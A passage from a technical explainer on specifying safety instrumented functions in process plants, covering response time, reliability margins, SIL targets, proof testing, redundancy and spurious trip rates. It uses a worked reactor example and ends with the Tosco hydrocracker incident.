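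Gould reports that many modern projects do simulate how the process changes over time. The two positions are compatible if the detail of the calculation depends on how much time there is to spare. A rough limit is enough when the equipment is many times faster than it needs to be, but a function with only a few seconds to spare needs a better calculation.

### Dividing the response time

Marszal objects to the wording of the standard, which asks for a response time for each SIF, and wants a limit for each component. If a whole function must respond in 10 seconds, the valve manufacturer, the logic solver programmer and the sensor supplier each need to know how much of that time their component can take.

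Kenexis writes one general response-time requirement for the whole plant, which allows 1 second for the sensor, 1 second for the logic solver and 8 seconds for the final element. Modern sensors and logic solvers typically take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each, well within their limits. Valves are slower. Marszal's rule of thumb is one second per inch of diameter, so a six-inch valve would close in about 6 seconds.

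Engineers then check each function against this default and record the exceptions. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, which brings the total to 32 seconds, so someone has to check that the process allows this before ordering the valve. A compressor that is spinning too fast may allow 2 seconds or less for the entire function, and the default would be dangerous. Using the default saves a lot of paperwork, but it is safe only if someone looks for these exceptions.

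PTQ's table of typical response times gives 5 to 40 seconds for a thermowell, while Marszal gives 1 second for a temperature sensor because he starts timing after the thermowell has heated up. An engineer who started timing when the process reached the trip temperature but allowed only 1 second for the sensor would miss most of the delay. On the reactor, the thermometer's one-minute lag can count as part of either the time to trip or the response time, but it must be counted exactly once.

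The specification also needs to define when the response is complete. In one example from the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, a heating system may only need to reduce the flow to less than 10% within one minute. In other examples, the valve may have to shut tightly within a few seconds. A valve that takes 70 seconds to close completely could meet the first requirement if the flow was below 10% by 60 seconds.

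For safety sensors connected to a digital network, the OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* defines the response time for the worst case, including errors and failures in the function. This time ends when the actuators reach their safe state, so the two minutes that the reactor's agent takes would fall outside it and need a separate allowance.

The separate data sheets that Marszal prefers can hide the link between trip point and valve speed. If the temperature rise accelerates, the reactor's trip point could be set as high as 143 °C with a valve that takes 8 seconds, but only 142 °C if the plant later fitted one that takes 30 seconds. The inequality relating trip point to response time therefore also has to be recorded.

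### How much time to keep in reserve

Marszal argues that a function only has to respond faster than the MERT. He rejects the common rule of thumb that it should respond in half the available time, which he compares to a version of the Nyquist sampling theorem, a result about how often to measure a changing signal.

Dearden, in a briefing note for a functional safety group at Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, gives the margin a more practical purpose. Equipment slows down in service. Dirt accumulates on a thermowell, for instance, or the seals around a valve stem begin to grip. The function should still be fast enough at the end of its mission time, which here means the period before the plant restores the equipment to as-new condition. If a device takes R seconds when new and slows by a fraction g a year, its response time after M years is

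R × e^(gM)

The sum for the sensor, logic solver and final element must remain below the time available after the trip point, less an allowance for errors in the trip setting. (For a process like the reactor, the agent's delay also has to come off.) Over ten years, the half-time rule corresponds to slowing by about 7% a year, a figure Dearden calls "disconcertingly high". He suggests three starting values:

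- 0.5% a year for logic and electrical devices that the process does not affect
- 2% for sensors and valves in clean service
- 7% where deposits, corrosion or similar effects are likely and nobody has better data

Suppose a function has 40 seconds available after all allowances, and its 30-inch valve gives it a response time of 32 seconds. This design fails the half-time rule because its response time exceeds 20 seconds. If the valve slows by 2% a year and the other parts by 0.5%, the response time will be just under 39 seconds after ten years, which is acceptable. If dirty service slowed the valve by 7% a year instead, the response time would exceed 40 seconds after a little more than three years, and the plant would need a faster valve or an overhaul before then.

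This is more persuasive than either applying the half-time rule or rejecting it outright. The rule makes no difference to the reactor, which has more than six minutes for a ten-second response, and it could make the 30-inch valve unnecessarily expensive to replace. But a function that takes 39 of its 40 seconds when new will soon become too slow. Dearden offers his percentages "for want of anything better", and actual slowing may not follow a smooth curve. He recommends measuring the response during proof tests, perhaps after 3, 6 and 12 months at first, and revising the estimate. The margin covers only gradual slowing, so a valve that suddenly jams, which is a random failure, should be counted in the failure probability.

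### A hazard too fast for a trip

No trip point works if the highest safe value falls below the normal range. If the reactor's temperature rises at v °C a minute, the limit becomes

T < 178 − v(3 + r)

With ten-second equipment, the overloaded batch from an earlier example, which heats at 12 °C a minute, needs a trip point below 140 °C, which is just possible. At 13 °C a minute, the limit falls below 137 °C, where normal batches would trip the function. A valve that opened instantly would raise the limit by only about 2 °C, because most of the delay comes from the thermometer and the agent.

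A flame can travel through a pipe faster than a valve can close. Suppose a 50-metre pipe carries vapour from a tank to a flare, and a flame travels back along it at 10 metres a second. The flame reaches the tank in 5 seconds, but a six-inch valve alone needs about 6 seconds to close. If the flame turned into a detonation at 1,800 metres a second, it would cover the distance in less than 0.03 seconds. Even a specialised explosion valve, which closes within hundredths of a second, might be too slow.

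The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance lists flame arrestors as a possible protective technology. A flame arrestor is a block of narrow metal channels that absorb heat from a flame until it goes out. It has no sensor or moving parts, so it needs no trip point or response time.

A safety instrumented function might still help if it acted on an earlier condition. Air may leak into the pipe for several minutes before the mixture can burn. A function that measured oxygen and injected nitrogen would have those minutes to act, whereas one triggered by the flame would be too late. Engineers who find a hazard too fast should therefore look for an earlier, slower change to measure.

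### A limit on something the plant does not measure

A sensor sometimes measures a different quantity from the one that creates the hazard. In Gould's case study of a UK refinery, water sprays cool steam before it enters older pipes with a design temperature of 280 °C. If the water fails, the steam gets hotter almost immediately, but the pipe metal takes several minutes to follow. The trip responds to the steam temperature, although the limit applies to the pipe wall.

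An instant trip at 280 °C would be safe but often unnecessary, because the control system might restore the cooling before the metal overheated. Gould's design instead has two trip settings. At 280 °C, the function waits five minutes before acting. At 400 °C, it acts at once. PTQ gives the simulation results for a partial and a total loss of spray water:

| | High-pressure spray water fails | All spray water fails |
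|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280 °C | 44 s | 6 s |
| Steam reaches 400 °C | not given | 3 min 47 s |
| Pipe wall reaches 280 °C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |
| Setting that trips the function | 280 °C, after 5 min | 400 °C, at once |
| Time left for the function to respond | 1 min 12 s | 1 min 19 s |

The delayed setting alone would not protect the pipe from a total failure. The steam would pass 280 °C after 6 seconds, and the five-minute wait would end at 5 minutes 6 seconds, exactly when the wall reached its limit, leaving no time to close the valve. The specification for this kind of trip point must include both a temperature and a duration.

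Gould estimates a response time of 15 to 60 seconds and leaves the instrument engineer to confirm it. A 60-second response would fail the half-time rule and leave little margin for wear. If the whole function slowed by 2% a year, that response would exceed 72 seconds after about nine years.

All these times depend on how accurately the simulation predicts heat flow from steam to metal. If a real pipe wall were thinner than the simulated one, it would heat faster, and the function would trip too late even with perfectly accurate steam thermometers, which would be a systematic failure.

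An indirect measurement can also be an advantage. In Marszal's account of a runaway reaction, rising pressure eventually bursts the vessel, but the temperature rises first and gives an earlier warning. Using temperature requires an extra allowance for its uncertain relation to pressure. Temperature can also vary within a vessel. If the hottest part of the example reactor could be 8 °C above the part around the thermometer, the limit for a steady rise would fall from 169 − 3r to 161 − 3r. A more accurate thermometer in the same place could reduce the 2 °C of sensor error, but it wouldn't reduce the 8 °C difference.

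## Target failure probability and safety integrity level

Even with the right trip point and a fast enough valve, the reactor's safety function will sometimes fail because a part has broken. Engineers state the target as an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) for a function in low demand mode, and as dangerous failures per hour for one in high demand or continuous mode. Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers one band on each scale.

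| Level | Low demand: PFDavg | Low demand: risk reduction | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^(−9) to 10^(−8) |

The risk reduction is 1 divided by the PFDavg, so a function that fails once in 200 demands makes the accident 200 times less frequent. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, SIL 1 and SIL 2 are typical of process shutdown functions, while SIL 3 applies to functions that are the last line of defence, such as isolating an oil well.

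### Why the two scales are not interchangeable

The same four safety integrity levels apply to two different quantities, the probability of failure per demand and the number of failures per hour. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, attributes the factor of 10,000 between their limits to the length of a year, roughly 10,000 hours. The two scales therefore agree at about one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails once in 100 demands allows one accident in 100 years, much like a continuous function that fails once in a million hours. With one demand in 100 years, the same failure probability allows only one accident in 10,000 years.

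The same equipment can also have different levels on the two scales. If a sensor, logic solver and valve together fail dangerously 1.5 times in a million hours, they are SIL 1 on the hourly scale, however often technicians test them. On the demand scale, by a calculation explained below, they reach SIL 2 with a test every six months and SIL 3 with a test every month. Testing helps on the demand scale because demands are so rare that a technician will usually find a fault before a demand occurs.

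An engineer who mixes the scales can badly overstate a function's reliability. If demands come 0.01 times a year and the function fails on 0.0033 of them, the vessel ruptures 0.000033 times a year, or about 4 × 10^(−9) times an hour. This is the frequency of ruptures, not of function failures, so looking it up in the hourly column wrongly gives SIL 4. The 2003 text of IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, allows engineers to use the hourly scale for a function in demand mode, but forbids them to factor in the demand rate or the test interval.

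Redmill, a safety consultant, makes a mistake of this kind when writing about the misuse of integrity levels. In his example, a protection system must reduce dangerous failures from 10^(−2) an hour to 10^(−9) an hour. He concludes that it needs a failure rate of 10^(−7) an hour and assigns it SIL 2. But the factor that reduces one hourly rate to another is a probability, so the system would have to fail no more than once in ten million demands, a hundred times stricter than the best that SIL 4 covers.

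### Deriving the reactor's target

The reactor's coolant pump fails 0.1 times a year. Suppose an alarm then gives the operator a chance to restore the cooling, and the operator fails to do so one time in ten. That is the most credit the guidance allows for an ordinary alarm. Suppose also that the owner tolerates 0.00005 ruptures a year, or one in 20,000 years. Then:

- demand rate = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year
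- highest acceptable PFDavg = 0.00005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.005
- risk reduction = 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200

A risk reduction of 200 falls within SIL 2. The specification should state the number as well as the level, because a function that fails once in 100 demands is at the limit of SIL 2 and would allow one rupture in 10,000 years, twice the frequency the owner tolerates. In an example from IEC, a valve must open within 2 seconds when vessel pressure reaches 2.6 bar, at "SIL 2" with a risk reduction of 150.

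The target depends heavily on how reliably the operator responds to the alarm. With the alarm at 140 °C, the operator has only 3 minutes 20 seconds before the trip, so assuming the operator succeeds nine times in ten is optimistic. If the operator failed half the time, the required risk reduction would rise to 1,000, the top of SIL 2. Without any credit for the operator, it would be 2,000, which is in SIL 3.

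Multiplying the three figures also assumes that the pump, the operator and the function fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the function share a thermometer, and faults in it cause a third of the function's failures. The function still fails on 0.005 of demands, but when the thermometer causes the failure, the operator hears no alarm either. Ruptures then occur 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years, which is four times as often as the owner tolerates.

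Redmill writes that this kind of arithmetic needs a very strong argument for independence. But the check for shared failures that the 2003 text requires may be qualitative, so a precise-looking target can depend on somebody's judgement that two failures are unrelated.

### Who decides what is tolerable

Someone has to choose the 0.00005, because no calculation gives it. IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that is accepted in a given context on the basis of society's current values. According to Lundteigen (2026) in *Functional Safety*, the criteria come from authorities, companies or society, depending on the industry. The reactor's owner might choose the figure as company policy, within any limits national law sets, and people near the vessel may have no direct say in it.

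Meeting the target may not be enough. The 2003 text describes a principle, accepted in many countries, that an owner should keep adding protection until the cost is disproportionate to the reduction in risk. UK law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. If one extra test a year would halve the rupture rate at a small cost, the owner might have to do it even though the reactor already meets its target.

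Redmill points out that this principle is hard to reconcile with a target fixed in the specification. Nobody knows what is reasonably practicable until the designers have compared their options and costs. He asks whether the integrity level should wait until then, but the designers need a target to start with. One solution is to treat 0.005 as an upper limit and look for cheap improvements once the design exists.

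### What one channel achieves

Engineers must next calculate whether the proposed equipment meets the target. Dangerous undetected failures matter most, because they stop the function from acting and automatic checks do not reveal them. Suppose they occur in the reactor's single chain of thermometer, logic solver and valve at a rate λ of 0.0000015 an hour, or about once every 76 years.

Technicians look for these hidden faults in a proof test every τ hours. Immediately after a successful test, the function works. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is about λt, so by the next test it has risen to λτ. The average over the interval is half of that:

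PFDavg ≈ λτ ÷ 2

| Time between tests | Chance of failure just before a test | PFDavg | Meets 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | 0.0131 | 0.0066 | No |
| 6 months (4,380 hours) | 0.0066 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| 3 months (2,190 hours) | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | Yes |

Yearly tests would put the function in SIL 2 but miss the reactor's target failure probability, which half-yearly tests meet with the same equipment. The test interval is therefore as much a part of the design as the valve, and postponing a test changes the function's reliability.

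The average is the right measure if demands are equally likely at any time. If the reactor's pump nearly always failed in September, and technicians tested the function in April and October, the probability of the function failing when needed would be about 0.006, and it would miss its target. Moving the tests to March and September would not help much, but moving them to February and August would.

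The failure rate also needs evidence, which under the 2003 text can come from a recognised industry source or from the plant's own experience in a similar environment. Experience must support the claimed time between failures with at least 70% confidence. For the reactor's rate, this means about 92 years of combined service without a dangerous failure.

### Proof tests that miss faults

The calculation so far assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault. A technician who sends a false high-temperature signal to the logic solver and watches the valve open has not tested the thermometer or confirmed that the agent can flow through the valve. The 2003 text allows engineers to test a system in parts or from end to end, meaning from the process fluid at the sensor to the process fluid at the final element.

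Suppose the half-yearly test finds 90% of the dangerous faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until the plant replaces the equipment after ten years. The average over those ten years is:

0.9 × 0.0033 + 0.1 × 0.0000015 × 87,600 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0095

The few faults that the test misses contribute more than twice as much to the failure probability as all the others, because they remain undetected for so long. The function is now barely within SIL 2. To meet the target of 0.005, the half-yearly test would have to find slightly more than 97% of the dangerous faults, so a more thorough test would help more here than a more frequent one.

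Testing can also reduce protection while it is under way. Disabling the function for eight hours during each half-yearly test while the reactor was running would add 0.0018 to the PFDavg and take it just above the target. The reactor works in batches, so technicians can test between them instead. A plant that runs for years between shutdowns needs equipment that allows testing during operation.

### Redundancy and common cause failure

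The alternative to more testing is a second channel. Suppose the reactor has two complete chains, either of which can inject the agent, and technicians test both once a year. If the chains fail independently, the chance that both have failed t hours after a test is (λt)². The average of this over the interval is (λτ)² ÷ 3, or 0.000058. (Squaring the single channel's average of 0.0066 gives a lower figure, 0.000043. That is too optimistic, because both channels are most likely to be out of order at the same time, late in the interval.)

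On paper, two ordinary channels now reach SIL 4. In practice some failures disable both, for example when dirt in a shared air supply jams both valves. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, uses β for the share of the failure rate that comes from common causes. With this share included, the result for two channels is:

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

The last term is the PFDavg of a single channel whose failure rate is β times the original. Adding channels does not reduce this term. The next table applies the same simple method to three channels tested yearly.

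| Arrangement | No common causes | 10% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| Two channels, either is enough | 0.000058 | 0.00070 |
| Three channels, any two are enough | 0.00017 | 0.00080 |
| Three channels, any one is enough | 0.0000006 | 0.00066 |

Doubling the equipment cuts the probability of failure by a factor of about nine. If the channels failed independently, the factor would be more than a hundred. As with the backup coolant pumps, adding a third channel barely helps, whereas reducing β to 5% would lower the failure probability of two channels to 0.00038. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes common cause failures by their root causes and by coupling factors, which make one cause affect several devices. In the air supply example, the dirt is the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. Engineers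 can filter the air or give each valve its own supply.

Staggering the tests helps too. If technicians test one channel in January and the other in July, each still gets one test a year, but a fault that has disabled both will show up within six months. This roughly halves the PFDavg, as long as technicians who find a fault in one channel then check the other. Engineers rarely do such calculations by hand. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) provides spreadsheet formulas that cover common causes, incomplete tests and staggered tests together.

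### Minimum fault tolerance

To qualify for an integrity level, a function needs a low enough PFDavg, and its parts must also meet the standards' minimum hardware fault tolerance. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous hardware faults a part of the system can have and still do its job. An M-out-of-N arrangement tolerates N − M faults, so two valves tolerate one fault if either is enough (one-out-of-two) and none if both have to work (two-out-of-two).

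The current minimums in the table come from a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics. They are lower than those of 2003.

| Level | Sensors and final elements, 2003 | Current |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SIL 2 | 1 | 0 in low demand mode, 1 in high demand or continuous mode |
| SIL 3 | 2 | 1 |
| SIL 4 | special requirements | 2 |

The 2003 minimum rises by one for devices whose failures are mostly dangerous and undetected. It falls by one for devices that have a good record in similar service and few settings, all of them protected. The reactor's single thermometer and valve would have needed this reduction to qualify for SIL 2 under the 2003 text. Under the current minimums, a single channel is enough in low demand mode if its PFDavg meets the target.

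The 2003 text justifies the rule on the grounds that designs involve many assumptions and failure rates are uncertain. Kenexis says more bluntly that the committee does not trust engineers to do the probability calculation properly. The reactor example shows why the rule is sensible. If the true failure rate were five times the assumed one, a single channel with half-yearly tests would have a PFDavg of 0.016 and would no longer meet SIL 2. Two channels with yearly tests and a β of 10% would have a PFDavg of 0.0044, which is still within the target.

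IEC 61508 offers another way to set the minimum, based on the safe failure fraction, which is the share of a device's failures that are either safe or found by automatic checks. PTQ (2024) reports that manufacturers have always tried to show a fraction of at least 60%, because it saves the cost of an extra valve at SIL 3. This is a poor incentive because more frequent safe failures also raise the fraction. A valve with equal rates of safe and dangerous undetected failures has a fraction of 50%. If its safe failures became 50% more frequent, the fraction would rise to 60%, but the valve would fail dangerously just as often and cause more false trips.

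### Development rigour

The PFDavg does not include errors in specification, design and software, so the standards address them through rules about how people work. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014) lists remedies from every stage of the life cycle, including a correct and complete specification, software testing, user documentation and control of modifications. The requirements become more rigorous at each higher SIL. Redmill describes those for SIL 1 as basic sound engineering: a quality system, documented and repeatable methods, thorough checking and independent assessment.

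Program sequence monitoring, for example, checks that software runs its steps in the right order. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3* reproduces a table from the standard that highly recommends this monitoring at every level. The required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

The 2003 text has a similar list of requirements for using a general-purpose programmable logic solver in a SIL 2 function based on its past record. The device must check that its variables are within a plausible range and protect its code against changes. It must have been tested with deliberately inserted faults. It must not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure itself dynamically.

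Following such rules gives a component a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) describes this as a non-numerical measure of how suitable a component is for a function at a given level. A component with capability 2 may serve in a SIL 2 function but not, by itself, in a SIL 3 one. *Rationale*, by the chip maker Microchip, explains that under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent components with capability 2 may together count as having capability 3. Two channels that run the same program are hardly independent. This provision covers only the rules about design errors, so engineers must still calculate the PFDavg.

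### Why the standard discourages SIL 4

SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industry. Under the 2003 text, engineers should avoid them where reasonably practicable, because such performance is difficult to achieve and maintain over the life of the plant. If the analysis calls for SIL 4, the team should consider a safer process or more layers of protection. If the team still wants a SIL 4 function, it must either demonstrate by analysis and testing that the function meets the target, or have both extensive operating experience with the components and enough failure data on them.

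SIL 4 would be hard to reach for the reactor. With two channels and a β of 10%, technicians would have to test both about every seven weeks to bring the PFDavg below 0.0001. They could also make mistakes during these tests. If they left both channels disconnected after one test in 1,000, and nobody noticed until the next test, this alone would make the function unavailable 0.1% of the time. That is ten times the SIL 4 limit, and more reliable valves would not reduce it.

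Spreading the risk reduction over several layers is usually easier. If the owner needed a risk reduction factor of 20,000, a factor of 200 from the reactor's function and 100 from an independent relief valve would provide it. A mistake in testing the function would then leave the relief valve working.

### The criticism of integrity levels

A single SIL therefore combines a calculated probability for hardware with working methods for software and design. Redmill objects that people treat the methods as proof of the probability. He cites a false argument that Hamilton and Rees described in 1999, in which a developer follows the SIL 3 process and concludes that the system is SIL 3. Following the process increases confidence in the system, but in Redmill's view the evidence is usually too weak to show that the system has reached the target failure rate. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*,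 a set of notes from the University of Glasgow, calls the reasoning circular. Developers use a recommended process because they cannot measure the failure rate of software, so they may also be unable to measure whether the process worked.

Redmill also criticises the label "SIL 3 pump", because a level belongs to a function in a particular application. The reactor's valve could carry a SIL 3 certificate, but if nobody tested it for ten years, a function that relied on it might not even reach SIL 2. He warns that standards differ in how they use the term. For example, a 1994 British guideline for car software sets the level by how hard the vehicle would be to control after a failure.

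The most specific evidence comes from Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, who argues that no technical basis links the recommended techniques to the failure rates. He gives figures from a project that followed a SIL 1 process for a program of 200,000 lines. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend, Bishop's team estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. If N faults remain at the start of T hours of testing, and the developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, his theory gives an upper limit on the failure rate afterwards:

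failure rate ≤ N ÷ (2.718 × T)

After 1,060 hours of testing, this implied at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1 on the hourly scale requires at least 100,000 hours. The limit is pessimistic, but Bishop thinks the true rate is at most about ten times better, which would still not meet SIL 1.

The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is far too short a time to show whether it met SIL 1. The claim that it did not therefore depends on Bishop's theory and on the estimate of remaining faults. The data also come from only one project, though Bishop considers them fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. His argument about program size does not depend on this project. A process that leaves three faults in every 1,000 lines leaves 3,000 in a program of a million lines, so the same techniques cannot guarantee the same failure rate for small and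 large programs. This favors the reactor, whose logic solver mainly has to compare a temperature with 150 °C.

The standard's defence is more modest than the claims its critics attack. According to a note in the 2003 text, the numbers provide an objective target for comparing designs, but engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. IEC adds that integrity levels were created because of systematic failures, as the earlier focus on random hardware failure no longer suited complex systems. Lundteigen and Rausand write that the rules ensure non-random failures have a negligible effect, but no one has shown this.

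Redmill would keep the levels as a convenient shorthand for requirements that engineers could also write out in full. He asks suppliers to state how they developed a product, who assessed it, the test results and how it has performed in use. For the reactor, the specification could state a PFDavg of 0.005 for random hardware failures and, separately, the SIL 2 rules for design and software, so that an engineer reading it would know which part of the claim came from a calculation.

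Bishop wanted a separate term for the integrity of software and some credit for using diverse subsystems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 partly meets both requests through systematic capability and the rule for combining independent components, but it does not adopt his main proposal, to define each software level by the chance that no dangerous fault remains. By his figures, after 10,000 hours of testing that chance would need to be about 73% for SIL 1 and 99.7% for SIL 3. Such a target would at least be based on the right quantity, but developers would need a reliable way to estimate the faults they had not found. A large project can extrapolate from hundreds of known faults, whereas the reactor's short program might have produced only two or three.

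## Maximum spurious trip rate

The specification also limits how often the function may act when there is no demand, because the target failure probability covers only failures to act on a demand. A function that opened the reactor's injection valve every morning would meet that target, since it would never miss a runaway reaction, but the plant would never finish a batch. A formal safety property needs such a limit for the same reason.

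In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) writes that safety engineers often ignore the requirement to specify a maximum spurious trip rate. The integrity level depends on dangerous failures, and neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 gives a formula for spurious trips.

### Operation, trip and shutdown

*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three events that engineers often call by the same name.

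| Term | What happens without a demand | On a reactor with three thermometers, any two of which can trip it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious operation | One component acts | One thermometer jumps to 160 °C |
| Spurious trip | The function acts | Two thermometers jump, and the valve opens |
| Spurious shutdown | The process stops, wholly or partly | A healthy batch stops reacting |

A single false reading does not open the valve, and a valve that opens after the batch has finished wastes some agent but does not stop the process. A process can also stop for reasons outside the safety system, such as a broken feed pump, so a plant's count of unexplained shutdowns is not its spurious trip rate.

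All three definitions refer to a specified demand. If a welding torch sets off a flame detector, the trip is spurious even though the flame is real, because it is not the fire that the function guards against.

### What causes a spurious trip

In their lecture slides *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the spurious trip rate by adding the contributions from component failures, false demands and detected faults.

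Component failures include a thermometer that reads too high and a burnt-out solenoid coil that lets the reactor's valve spring open.

False demands come from outside the equipment. The system may respond to reflected sunlight as if it were a fire, or it may correctly detect a flame from welding. Extra detectors do little to prevent these trips if they all face the same torch. If welding set off a fire function once in five years, it would add 0.2 trips a year.

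Detected faults add to the spurious trip rate if the system is set to trip on them. Suppose the reactor has one thermometer, which gives a false high reading 0.000002 times an hour and develops a dangerous but detectable fault 0.000003 times an hour. If both trip the reactor, the thermometer causes a false trip about once in 23 years. If a detected fault only raises an alarm, false trips fall to about once in 57 years, but the reactor runs unprotected during the repair.

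Utility failures can also cause spurious trips. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) describes these trips as a side effect of designing equipment to go to its safe state when a part fails or it loses power. The reactor's valve opens when it loses compressed air, so an air supply that failed once in ten years would add 0.1 trips a year. An energise-to-trip valve would avoid these trips but would not open without air.

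Errors in the control logic are harder to count. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman) uses model checking to look for them. This formal method examines every possible behaviour of a model of the system.

### The voting trade-off

If any k of n sensors can trip a function, any k false readings can trip it too. At least n − k + 1 sensors must therefore be free of false readings to prevent a spurious trip, so a k-out-of-n vote for tripping is an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n vote against spurious trips. In Ye's example, any two of five sensors can trip the function, so at least four must be free of false readings.

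Suppose each of the reactor's thermometers gives a false high reading 0.000002 times an hour, 10% of these failures have a common cause, and a repair takes 8 hours. With one thermometer, false readings trip the reactor about 0.018 times a year. If any one of three thermometers can trip it, the rate triples to about 0.053 a year.

In a two-out-of-three arrangement, a second thermometer has to fail before technicians have repaired the first. Let λ be the failure rate of one thermometer and β the share with a common cause. The first independent failure occurs at a rate of 3(1 − β)λ. The chance that one of the other two then fails during the repair is about 2(1 − β)λ × repair time. Multiplying these and adding the common causes gives:

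spurious trip rate = 6 × [(1 − β)λ]² × repair time + βλ

The result is about 0.0018 trips a year, or one every 570 years. Independent failures alone would cause one about every 730,000 years, so almost all false trips come from common-cause failures.

The lecture slides omit the square on (1 − β) in one line, although the general formula on the previous slide includes it. Here the omission would raise the independent part by 11% but barely change the total. Ye reports a more basic error in a technical report from ISA, the American automation society. Its formula for two-out-of-four voting omits the conversion to three-out-of-four needed to calculate false trips.

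The slides also reject the formula (3 − 2β)λ for one-out-of-three voting because it implies that common causes reduce the number of trips. Common causes should reduce it, because a single disturbance that makes all three thermometers read high trips the reactor once, whereas three separate failures would trip it three times. The corrected rate is 0.049 a year instead of 0.053, and the slides' own comparison table makes the same correction for two sensors.

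The next table adds the opposite failure, missing a real high temperature. The assumed chance of this is 1% for each thermometer, again with 10% common cause.

| Thermometers needed for a trip | Chance of missing a demand | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 0.018 |
| One of two | 0.11% | 0.035 |
| Two of two | 1.9% | 0.0018 |
| One of three | 0.10% | 0.053 |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.0018 |
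| Three of three | 2.8% | 0.0018 |

With two thermometers, the owner can reduce either missed demands or false trips, but a two-out-of-three vote reduces both. It misses slightly more demands than a one-out-of-three vote but causes only a thirtieth of the false trips. Requiring all three thermometers to agree makes the function much more likely to miss a demand and prevents hardly any more false trips.

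The accuracy of the 0.0018 figure depends on the assumed 10%. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that IEC's checklist for estimating common causes of dangerous failures may not suit spurious failures. A stuck actuator, for example, stops a valve from closing when it should but cannot make it close too early. They also show that the PDS method, a Norwegian approach to reliability calculations, doubles the common cause term for two-out-of-three voting, which would give 0.0035 trips a year.

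Better voting among the sensors also does not reduce false trips caused by the rest of the chain. If the logic solver trips falsely 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour and the valve opens by itself 4 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, the whole function trips falsely about 0.041 times a year, or once in 24 years. The valve causes 85% of those trips. Including the unreliable air supply raises the total to 0.14 a year.

### When a "safe" failure is dangerous

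Under IEC 61508, a failure is "safe" if it makes the safety function act without a demand or makes it more likely to do so. The word makes sense for this hazard, since a false injection of the agent cannot rupture the reactor. OREDA, a source of reliability data for the oil industry, classes the same failures as "critical" because they interrupt production.

Sometimes the false action is itself the hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of an airbag that inflates during normal driving and an oil separator outlet valve that closes by mistake.

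A false trip can also cause harm later, when the plant restarts. Suppose one in 10,000 reactor restarts leads to an accident as bad as a rupture. With one false trip a year, restarts alone would cause 0.0001 such accidents a year, twice the 0.00005 that the owner tolerates. The last term in Fowler's formula covers this new risk from incorrect or spurious action.

The same arithmetic can set a limit on false trips. If the owner set aside 0.00001 accidents a year for restarts after false trips, the function could trip falsely no more than once in ten years. That would leave 0.00004 accidents a year for ruptures, so the function's target failure probability would have to fall from 0.005 to 0.004. The single chain with half-yearly tests would still meet this target, with a failure probability of 0.0033.

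Frequent false trips also weaken operators' trust in a function, and Ye warns that operators may respond by bypassing it, temporarily or permanently. Suppose a plant has 50 functions, each with 0.01 real demands and 0.041 false trips a year. Its operators see about two false trips a year and one real one every two years, so most trips are false. If they bypassed the reactor's function 5% of the time, it would fail on at least 5% of demands, ten times its original target. Operators might similarly start to ignore an AI monitor that gave mostly false alarms.

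### The hydrocracker at the Tosco refinery

A hydrocracker uses hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter fuels. If the reaction runs away, operators can stop it by opening the depressuring valve, which sends the reactor's contents to a flare. Ed Marszal explains in a Kenexis podcast that opening this valve by mistake may create a flare large enough to injure people on the site, and that liquid may damage the flare system. The sudden loss of pressure can also damage the reactor's metal lining, which may lead to corrosion and eventually a leak.

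The Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, required its operators to depressure the hydrocracker if any reactor temperature passed 427 °C (800 °F). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1998) investigated why the operators did not do so before a fatal explosion.

In July 1992, two depressurings on consecutive days started grass fires at the flare, and the first also released a cloud of flammable vapour. Abhari and Tomlinson (2023) write in *Seven minutes to failure* that the refinery's managers then worried about setting fire to a neighbouring wildlife preserve. Returning to normal production after a depressuring also took about two days. When reactor temperatures rose to nearly 540 °C in March 1996 and again on 19 January 1997, the operators stopped the oil feed instead of depressuring, and the temperatures fell.

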